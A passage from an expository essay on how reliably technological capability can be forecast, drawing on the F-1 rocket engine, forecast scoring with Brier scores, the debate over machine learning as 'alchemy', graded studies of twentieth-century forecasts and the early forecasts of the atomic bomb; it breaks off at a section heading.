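# How far technological capability can be forecast in fields that advance by trial and error

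## What a forecast of capability can rest on

A capability forecast is a prediction of what a technology will be able to do, how well, or by when. Governments and companies commit money based on these forecasts years before anyone can check them. The forecasts are much more reliable in some fields than in others.

In January 2006 NASA launched the New Horizons probe towards Pluto with a calculated arrival time. The journey of almost ten years and three billion miles took about one minute less than predicted at launch (NASA, 2015), and the probe passed through a target window of 60 by 90 kilometres. Being able to fire thrusters on the way gave the probe some help in keeping to its timetable, but NASA could not have set that timetable without the calculation.

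A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by working through data. The team that trains one knows every line of the code but still learns most of what the network can do by testing it afterwards. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen (2026) writes that physics predicts the path of rockets, whereas AI advances largely through big experiments and scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks).

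### Theory-led and trial-led fields

A field is theory-led to the extent that people can use tested theory to calculate how a device will perform before anyone builds it, and trial-led to the extent that they learn this mainly by building, testing and adjusting. These are the ends of a range, and different aspects of a single machine's performance can fall near opposite ends.

The F-1 rocket engine is a good example. Five F-1s drove the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket of the Apollo Moon programme. According to Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, the designers derived the shape of the combustion chamber and nozzle with a high degree of confidence in how they would perform. The finished engine reached about 94% of the theoretical value for characteristic velocity, a measure of how effectively the chamber burns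 its propellant. (Some of that confidence came from test programmes on earlier engines, so even this part of the design had trial in its ancestry.)

Whether the flame would burn steadily was a separate question. The pressure in a large engine can start to swing violently, and in NASA's account the engineer Sonny Morea recalls that this instability would burn through the F-1's thrust chamber in milliseconds. Between January 1959 and May 1960, the developers ran 44 full-scale tests of the injector, the plate that sprays fuel and liquid oxygen into the chamber. Twenty became unstable on their own, with pressure swings well above the chamber's average pressure.

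The engineers had no theory that could predict which injector would cure the F-1 engine's combustion instability, so they searched by testing. Project First, which ran from October 1962 to September 1966, used about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the engine's development. Its engineers tried fourteen injection patterns and fifteen layouts of baffles, the copper dividers that split the injector's face into compartments. They set off small explosive charges inside the running engine to see whether the disturbance died away. According to NASA, 65 F-1 engines flew on 13 Saturn V flights between 1967 and 1973 without any combustion instability. Three decades after the programme began, Oefelein and Yang still described data from full-scale engine tests as the most reliable source of information for designers.

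So if the same engineers had forecast the F-1's thrust and when the engine would run stably, both in the same year, the two forecasts would have deserved very different amounts of trust.

### Derivation, trend extrapolation and judgement

A derivation is a forecast calculated from a theory and measured constants, so it doesn't require earlier observations of the particular thing being forecast. For example, heating a litre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so heating it from 20 °C to 100 °C takes about 336 kilojoules. A 2-kilowatt kettle supplies 2 kilojoules a second, so it would boil the water in about 168 seconds, or a little longer in practice because some of the heat escapes.

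Trend extrapolation assumes that a measured pattern will continue, without explaining the pattern. If parents measure their child every birthday and find that the child has grown six centimetres in each of the last four years, they can expect six more by the next birthday and will probably be close. But the same rule wrongly predicts that an eight-year-old who is 128 centimetres tall will be 2.48 metres tall at twenty-eight.

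A forecast rests on judgement when it comes from someone's assessment without a stated calculation. For example, a builder looks round an old kitchen and says the new one will take six weeks. The builder may well be right, and may know a good deal that would be hard to put into a formula. But the client can't check how the builder reached the estimate, only how accurate the builder's past estimates have been.

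That record can serve as a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, or how often the thing happened before. If two of this builder's last twenty kitchens took six weeks or less, the base rate for keeping the six-week promise is 10%. But the forecaster has to choose the class. All of this builder's kitchens, all kitchens in the town, and all kitchens in old houses with bad wiring will give different base rates, and arithmetic can't settle which is the right one. The choice is harder for a technology without close precedents, because every candidate class is either very small or full of cases that are not much like it.

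Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write on AI policy, similarly divide estimates into deductive, inductive and subjective ones. Most forecasts mix the three. A derivation needs measured constants, and anyone extending a trend must first judge which trend to extend and over what period.

It matters whether a forecast rests on derivation, extrapolation or judgement, because they fail in different ways. A derivation fails when the theory omits an important process, as calculations of the F-1's steady performance omitted the pressure swings. An extrapolation fails when whatever produced the pattern stops, and it gives no warning because the method doesn't identify that cause. Judgement can fail for any reason, and the reason is often unclear afterwards.

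### Whether, how well, when and at what cost

People often confuse four claims about a technology: that it is possible, that it will perform at a certain level, that it will arrive by a certain date, and that it will cost a certain amount. Evidence for one can be nearly useless for judging the others.

Some early aviation forecasts were wrong about whether flight was possible, when it would arrive, or what it would cost. *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* collects several examples, though it comes from a trade magazine, Business Jet Traveler, so the exact wordings deserve some caution. It quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin declaring in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. A New York Times editorial in 1903, the year the Wright brothers first flew, predicted that flight was one million to ten million years away. Another forecaster accepted that a machine might carry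 one or two passengers across the Atlantic but thought the expense would be prohibitive. Wilbur Wright admitted in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years.

Building the machine did not obviously make Wilbur Wright better at forecasting dates. In the letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* of 1 January 1908, he told Chanute, an engineer and fellow aviation enthusiast, that he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the flying problem independently. He also noted, with some satisfaction, that two years had passed since French rivals promised to surpass the Wrights within three months. Twelve days later, Henri Farman won the Grand Prix d'Aviation in France with a circular flight of more than a kilometre. One could argue either way about whether this proved Wright's forecast wrong, because it depends on what counts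 as solving the flying problem.

Theory tends to help most with two of the four claims, possibility and performance. It helps least with dates, because a date also depends on how many people work on the problem, how much money they have and how many approaches fail along the way. The F-1's developers were running full-scale injector tests in January 1959, but the engine did not qualify to carry astronauts until September 1966.

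### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast if its meaning is still unclear after the event, as Wright's is. Once the claim is definite, the right measure depends on its form. For a quantity such as a speed or a price, one reports the difference or ratio between the forecast and the outcome. Forecasts of probability need a different measure, so the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, sorts its scoring methods by the type of forecast.

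The standard tool for probabilities comes from the weather service as well. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. In its common modern form, the Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

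Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, without needing to know anything about the events.

Because the penalty is the squared error, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 1.0 has no penalty seven times in ten and a penalty of 1 the other three, so its expected penalty is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. In general, if the true chance is *q*, the expected penalty for a forecast of *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which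 is zero when *p* equals *q*.

A Brier score means little without a simple baseline for comparison. Brier's own example used ten forecasts of rain or no rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.095, after halving his figure to convert his 0-to-2 scale to the modern 0-to-1 scale. Someone who said 0.3 every time, with no ability to tell a wet period from a dry one, would have scored 0.21. That is the score to beat, rather than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5. For rare events, the baseline is even further below 0.25. If something happens one time in twenty, a forecaster who always says 0.05 will score about 0.048, which looks excellent but requires no ability to predict when the event will happen.

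Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the occasions on which a forecaster says 75%, about three quarters should turn out yes. The forecasting specialist Stephan Kolassa gives a worked example with 64 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Times the event happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
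| 0.25 | 16 | 3 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.875 |

The forecaster is well calibrated in the middle of the table but overconfident at the ends, where two of the eight events the forecaster ruled out happened anyway. The Brier score is 0.199. The event happened in 30 of 64 cases, so a second forecaster who gave that base rate every time would have scored 0.249. The second forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated but unable to tell one case from another. Calibration is therefore necessary but easy to achieve. Brier made much the same point when he wrote that the most useful forecasts are generally those near the extremes.

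Real forecasters often do worse than Kolassa's invented one. Brier also grouped 85 actual rain forecasts into five bands by stated probability, and it rained no more than half the time in any band, even the top one, which ran from 0.80 to 1.00.

Both examples rely on repetition, which is seldom possible in technology, where a milestone such as the first flight happens only once. Even with 64 forecasts, the top row of the table contains only eight, and one event more or less would change its observed frequency by 12.5 percentage points. A person who gives a 70% chance that some machine will exist by a stated year has made a single forecast, and its outcome alone will be very weak evidence of whether 70% was a sensible number.

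A partial remedy is the backtest, which tests a forecasting method on past data using only what was known at each date. The parents with the door frame could cover all the marks after the fifth birthday, predict the sixth, uncover it, predict the seventh, and so on. This turns one history into several trials, but it is hard to keep later knowledge out. Brier's baseline of 0.3, for example, used the fact that it rained on three occasions out of ten, which nobody knew beforehand. He noted that a forecaster who had used a long-run rate of 0.2 instead would have scored slightly worse (0.22 on the modern scale). Later knowledge also enters, less obviously, when someone picks a method because it fits the past and then reports how well it "predicted" that past.

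### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, AI researchers argued publicly about how far their field was led by theory and how far by trial and error. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in an award speech at NIPS, a leading conference on machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data), that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that he granted alchemy had worked up to a point, since alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But they also believed that they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi complained that researchers often could not explain why their models worked, while such systems were entering health care and public debate.

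Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then head of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued mainly that engineering artefacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics. Theorists, he wrote, prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become practically important. He compared sticking to methods with good theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them elsewhere. As a warning, he pointed out that his own field had dropped neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that their training would converge on a solution, although in practice it did.

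The steam engine supports LeCun's point that technology can come before the theory that explains it. In 1824, about half a century after James Watt's improved engine, the French engineer Sadi Carnot wrote that the theory of steam engines was very little understood and that attempts to improve them were "directed almost by chance". Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, a column that largely agrees with LeCun, adds the example of shipbuilding, which relied on experience for millennia before nineteenth-century scientists developed equations for the motion of fluids.

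But Carnot went on to ask whether improvements in steam engines have a limit, which tinkering had not settled. His answer made forecasting possible where it had not been before. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) explains that the work an ideal engine can extract from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. In the modern form of the result, the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot), with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 160 °C (433 kelvin) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 kelvin) therefore cannot turn more than about 28% of its heat into work, however well it is designed. This limit applies even to engines that have not been built yet, but it does not predict how close the next engine will come to it, or in what year.

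LeCun's history therefore shows that trial and error can succeed without theory, but not that anyone can predict what the trials will yield. The aeroplane, another of his examples, suggests that people can't, given the records of the Wrights and their French rivals. His list also includes only devices that worked. Alchemists too experimented for centuries without a sound theory, and they got glass and medicines but no gold. LeCun was, however, defending the use of poorly understood methods, not the forecasting of their results, and his history supports that defence quite well.

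In his story about the abandoned neural networks, however, the lack of a theory led researchers to expect too little. Lacking a theory is a reason to be less certain about what a technology will do, and to allow for the chance that it will do much better than the sceptics suppose.

Rahimi and LeCun ended up closer to agreement than they began. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important and speed the field up. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let people share what the best practitioners know by instinct. LeCun replied that simple theorems specific to neural networks might not exist, for the same reason that there is no exact formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity. *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, by Hutson in the journal Science, reports that Rahimi and several colleagues followed up in 2018 with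 a paper documenting examples of the problem he had raised.

No exact formula gives the motion of many bodies under gravity, but NASA could still send a probe to Pluto because a computer can work out that motion step by step, much faster than the planets move. There is no close equivalent for a neural network. Working out step by step what training will produce is the same as training the network, so the calculation takes as much computation as the experiment it was supposed to replace.

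### What deep learning can predict

Nguyen's account of deep learning, which is machine learning with large, many-layered neural networks, starts from a similar oddity. A physicist's predictions can fail because the model does not match the material in the laboratory. A neural network has no such gap, since it consists entirely of mathematics and code. Its behaviour is still hard to predict because it has an enormous number of parameters and deeply nested functions, and because the data are messy. Researchers mostly respond by starting from a result they can reproduce and exploring outwards from it, and they seldom set out to confirm a prediction made in advance.

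Nguyen finds a few predictions that hold over a long range. The best known come from scaling laws, fitted formulas that describe how a model's training loss (the prediction error it is trained to reduce) falls as developers add computing power, data or parameters. This pattern has held across many orders of magnitude, so developers can estimate a large model's final loss before paying to train it, although researchers continue to revise the exact form of the laws. Other results come from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, where the equations are much simpler. Researchers can use these results to predict how the best learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the network) changes as a model grows.

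The scaling laws are trend extrapolation, and the learning-rate results are the closest thing deep learning has to derivation. Nguyen also mentions recent work arguing that a scientific theory of deep learning is beginning to emerge.

His list of what researchers cannot predict covers much of what a user would want to know. No theory predicts when a network will cope with material unlike its training data, or even provides a generally reliable definition of "unlike". Nor does any theory predict when a network will withstand adversarial examples, inputs with tiny alterations that cause it to make confident mistakes. Despite the learning-rate results, developers have no general principles for choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts, so they search, tune by hand and rely on intuition. Because results depend heavily on those settings, it is often unclear whether one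 method has beaten another on its merits.

This puts deep learning well towards the trial-led end, although one quantity, training loss, can be extrapolated dependably over some range. Training loss is an average error rather than a capability, and knowing it to three decimal places is not enough to predict which tasks the finished system will be able to do.

Nguyen suggests that progress in AI could still be so fast because the scores researchers use to judge one system are also the targets they optimise the next one for, so they can improve it without understanding it. Medicine cannot iterate this way, for practical and ethical reasons, and traditional engineering relies on designs that people work out by hand, guided by theory. He regards the present imbalance as a feature of deep learning, not of AI as such. In the older symbolic approach, programmers wrote explicit rules, and a person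 could trace exactly what a program was doing and why, but those programs performed poorly outside carefully restricted settings.

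## Long-range technology forecasts of the twentieth century

Researchers have graded several long lists of twentieth-century technology forecasts with dates attached. These lists are much better evidence than any single prediction. Few of the forecasts were derived from theory, so the grades give a rough idea of how well people forecast when they have no theory to calculate from.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

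In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Richard Albright reported how accurate these forecasts had been in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Eight experts from industry and universities independently gave each forecast a mark from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a forecast counts as accurate even if four experts give it a 1 and the other four give it a 3.

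About 45% of the forecasts passed. The panel rated four highest: cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers with many applications. The four it rated lowest were cheap missile defence, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and two forecasts of human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years.

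Whether 45% is a bad result depends partly on how sure Kahn and Wiener were, which Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tried to work out for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation a great likelihood, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Their wording is ambiguous, but they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one in favour, or 83%. Muehlhauser argues that they must therefore have put each of the main hundred above 83%.

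If so, Kahn and Wiener were very overconfident. Suppose they gave every forecast a 90% probability. With 45 in 100 coming true, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every forecast 50%. Even 65% for each, the low end of what Muehlhauser thinks "a great likelihood" might mean, would score 0.29. Kahn and Wiener wrote that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but this is hard to reconcile with calling a hundred innovations very likely.

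Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups, and those about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while no other group did better than about 50%. Albright suggests that the difference came from steady trends, because by 1967 people could already see computing and communication equipment becoming more capable and cheaper. The best-known of these trends is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Someone who expects computers to keep getting cheaper can infer that businesses will use them everywhere, without knowing how anyone will build them, but forecasters had no comparable trend for hibernation.

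This explanation is plausible, but Albright offered it after seeing the results. A visible trend also did not guarantee an accurate forecast, since airliners had been getting faster for decades by 1967 and then stopped getting faster.

### The effect of method and horizon

The largest studies grading the accuracy of forecasts began as work for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline to compare new forecasting methods against. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published the results of the first round, which covered about 300 forecasts, in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, field and horizon (the number of years between the forecast and its target date).

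A forecast counted as a success if its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the horizon, the time between the forecast and that date. A 1990 forecast that a device would exist in 2000 succeeded only if the device first appeared between 1997 and 2003.

Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. About 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those eleven years or more ahead did, according to the summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Accuracy fell even though the scoring rule gives longer forecasts more leeway, with six years on each side for a twenty-year forecast and eighteen months for a five-year one.

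Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts, but that events forecast by experts were the most likely to have happened at all, on time or not. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. But Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that Americans with expertise in the specific field were no better than anyone else at predicting what would happen. Fewer than half of the predictions he examined had come true or were on the way to doing so.

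Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, led a larger second round in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them against later evidence. Short-range forecasts and forecasts based on numerical trends again did best. The team also tried and failed to build a model that could predict a forecast's accuracy from its attributes.

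Open Philanthropy then commissioned Mullins to study only forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, including forecasts about population, energy and the economy. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 769 forecasts from 16 documents and checked 435 of them against what happened. Under the same 30% rule, 152 of the 435 (35%) succeeded. Of the 32 checked forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book, 12 succeeded.

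This time the horizon made no clear difference to the success rate, which was 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty years and 36% beyond twenty. Technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time, well above the 14% for long forecasts in the first round. The steep decline with distance in the first round may therefore be partly due to which documents the first team happened to collect.

Method still seemed to matter:

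| Method | Successes | Verified forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |

(The table omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.)

Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 report from the research institute RAND, so the 16% figure mostly reflects the accuracy of that report rather than of experts in general. Success also varied widely within the quantitative group, from 68% for a NASA study of space technology to 20% for a United Nations study of agriculture. The largest set of forecasts in that group was the UN's forecasts of urban and rural population, and populations tend to change slowly. Some of the apparent difference between methods could therefore be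 a difference between subjects.

Futurists have a reputation for naming dates that are too early, and the blog post *Futurism's Track Record* reports the same impression from its author's reading of many old predictions. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found, however, that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. But Mullins could calculate date errors only for events that had happened, so Mullins's even split leaves out the most overoptimistic forecasts, such as one of flying cars on every street by 2010.

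### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They took 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists graded the forecasts, with at least four grading each one.

A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, at least one technologically developed country had the technology on sale, in use (even experimentally), or at Technology Readiness Level 8, which means that a complete system has passed its tests. Assessors could also give partial credit. The average mark was 0.76.

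Kott and Perconti's 76% and Fye and colleagues' 14% differ at least partly because the studies used different scoring rules. Suppose a 1996 forecast said an army would field a certain weapon in 2020, and an army fielded it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, but it would fail under the 30% rule, which required the weapon to arrive between about 2013 and 2027.

The accuracy measured in Kott and Perconti's data also depends on what counts as a correct forecast. It rises to 81% if every statement with a mark of at least 0.5 counts, and to 89% if every statement that pointed to a still promising area of research counts, even if nobody has built the technology. Kott and Perconti (2025) put accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition, in a NATO Defense College paper, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*

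They made other choices that could affect the result. They removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". They also combined predictions from several authors, so their list includes both a prediction of aircraft lasers able to destroy other aircraft and a prediction that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. One of two opposing predictions will usually be counted as correct, but there are too few such pairs here to explain much of the 0.76.

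The gap Albright found between fields appeared again. The 38 statements about sensing, command, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues had also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, though their data did not explain why. The advantage of information technology is probably real, since it appears in three separate collections. Albright's explanation is less certain. Kott and Perconti call the reasons far from obvious and suggest that the technologies differ in nature and maturity.

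### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply was that past thinkers had been bad at predicting the future, so he asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to grade predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and are famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their forecasts.

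*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports that Asimov and Clarke each got about half of their predictions right and Heinlein about 35%, mostly looking thirty years or more ahead. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to read documents and books. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Karnofsky found Asimov impressive and Heinlein poor, and thought the group had done about as well as one might expect from thoughtful people who were not trying very hard.

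A blogger started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, graded the predictions in their books and interviews, and reached a harsher verdict. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had made predictions that were too vague or too far in the future to score.

These are different people from Karnofsky's three, so grading may not explain the gap. Kurzweil's case still suggests that grading matters a great deal. His accuracy is often given as 86%, but the blogger checked the list of predictions cited for that figure and arrived at the 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. For 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

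Arb's graders had to make difficult choices too. Most predictions had no clear date, so the graders generally gave them the average horizon of that author's dated predictions. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots and an airborne military command post. When a reader objected, the data collector agreed to change the grade to ambiguous, but the reader replied that the prediction was a complete miss.

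Karnofsky says past forecasters could be badly overconfident and still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. That seems correct, and it is a fair response to the case against Kahn and Wiener. But it answers that case only if the successful predictions were hard to make. Arb scored the difficulty of predictions from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The scorers had to guess what had seemed obvious decades earlier, even though they already knew what had happened since. Karnofsky accepts that there is no clear quantitative benchmark for a good forecasting record.

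### Why these records teach so little

Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past long-range forecasts to learn from and concluded, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, that they taught him little of value. He had considered studies by Albright, Fye, Mullins, and Kott and Perconti.

Many forecasts are too vague to grade. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked by measurement, but a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 did not specify how accurate they had to be. Mullins found another vague forecast in the RAND report, that the military would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Because the bazooka had arrived in 1942, her team assumed they had probably misunderstood the prediction.

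Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so graders usually can't check their calibration. A grader can't tell from a word such as "likely" whether a forecaster was 50% or 90% sure. Muehlhauser had to reconstruct Kahn and Wiener's confidence from a remark about betting odds.

The forecasts also usually lack a baseline. Anyone can get a high score by predicting easy things, such as a world population above five billion in ten years' time. A poll of educated people from the same year, or a simple extension of the existing trend, would show how much the forecasters had added. Mullins reports that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser does not find her model of guessing convincing, or the one that Fye and colleagues used. A random guess has a known chance of success when a question offers a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders will expand, contract or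 stay the same, but the chance is much less clear when the guess must name both a new technology and its date.

Even a reliable difference between two methods would not show that the method caused it, because nobody assigned methods to forecasts at random. It is also unclear how hard the forecasters tried to be right, since many had no plan to check their predictions at a set date. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies, including their funders, ever checked whether the forecasts had come true.

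## The atomic bomb: a forecast derived from physics

Few of the forecasts in those graded lists came from a calculation. One famous forecast that did was made in 1940, when two physicists in Birmingham calculated that a small lump of uranium could wreck the centre of a city. Seven years earlier, the world's leading nuclear physicist had called atomic power moonshine. The change came from one discovery and a few measurements made in between.

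### What physicists could calculate in 1933

By the early 1920s, physicists could already calculate how much energy atoms hold. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes how the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington drew attention in 1920 to a small gap in the atomic weights. Four hydrogen atoms weigh 4 × 1.008 = 4.032 units, while the helium atom they could form weighs 4. If they combined, about 0.8% of their mass would become energy, according to Einstein's *E* = *mc*². One gram of hydrogen would release about 700 billion joules, roughly as much as burning 24 tonnes of coal. In 1922 Francis Aston, who had measured the weights, claimed that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back.

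Physicists still did not know how to get the energy out. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each hit released a great deal of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced. In September 1933 Rutherford said in a speech that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein were among the physicists who agreed with him.

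Europhysics News (2011) points out that Rutherford was right about single reactions, but that his conclusion did not hold for a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of one after reading about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalls realizing as he crossed a London street that some element might emit two neutrons (uncharged particles from the nucleus) each time it absorbed one. Those two could split two more nuclei, and so on, giving about a thousand neutrons after ten rounds and a million after twenty.

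Szilard knew what property to look for, but he had no theory from which to predict which element had it, or whether any did. His first candidate was beryllium, which was heavy enough to break apart according to the published atomic masses. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. He then proposed testing all 92 elements one by one, but could not interest other physicists in the idea. On this question, nuclear physics relied on trial and error as much as the search for a stable F-1 injector did. In December 1938, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent on the chain reaction because he couldn't get one to work.

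### Fermi's ten per cent

That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin reported finding barium, a much lighter element, among the products of uranium bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two, a process called fission. Szilard saw at once that the fragments would have excess neutrons. If they released enough of them, uranium was the element he needed for a chain reaction.

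Early in 1939 Szilard sent this idea to Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, through their colleague Isidor Rabi. According to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and that by "remote" he meant ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote when the event might kill you.

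A chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission releases, which nobody had yet measured. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon at Columbia University, and Fermi detected them in a separate experiment. A chain reaction was still not certain, because neutrons can escape or be absorbed without causing fission, but in December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor. Fermi's forecast of ten per cent therefore has a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which is poor, though it is the score of a single forecast.

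### A pound of uranium

Frisch moved to Birmingham in 1939, where Rudolf Peierls had just published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, explains that Peierls had put no numbers into his formula because physicists knew the necessary constants only roughly. Around February 1940, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that Bohr had identified as splitting readily. They estimated the constants and calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams.

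Frisch and Peierls told the British government in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that such a bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. Most of their forecast rested on facts that recent research had "very safely established". Their estimate of the critical size, "roughly a pound or so", relied on unconfirmed theory, and they called it the only uncertainty. A larger critical size would make the bomb harder to build, and measurements on a small separated sample would settle the size. They said the cost was not prohibitive, but they had too little experience of large chemical plants to estimate it.

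The government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to check this. Its report (MAUD Committee, 1941) said that the group had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but had been persuaded. The committee now expected a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 to match 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant able to supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a US government history, calls the committee's report the most influential study of whether a bomb was feasible. In July 1941, a draft reached Vannevar Bush, who was overseeing American war research.

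The committee derived from physics that a bomb was possible, but the report's date for it was an industrial judgement. Imperial Chemical Industries supplied the date after consulting an engineer at another firm, on the assumption that no major unforeseen difficulty would arise.

### The forecasts against the outcomes

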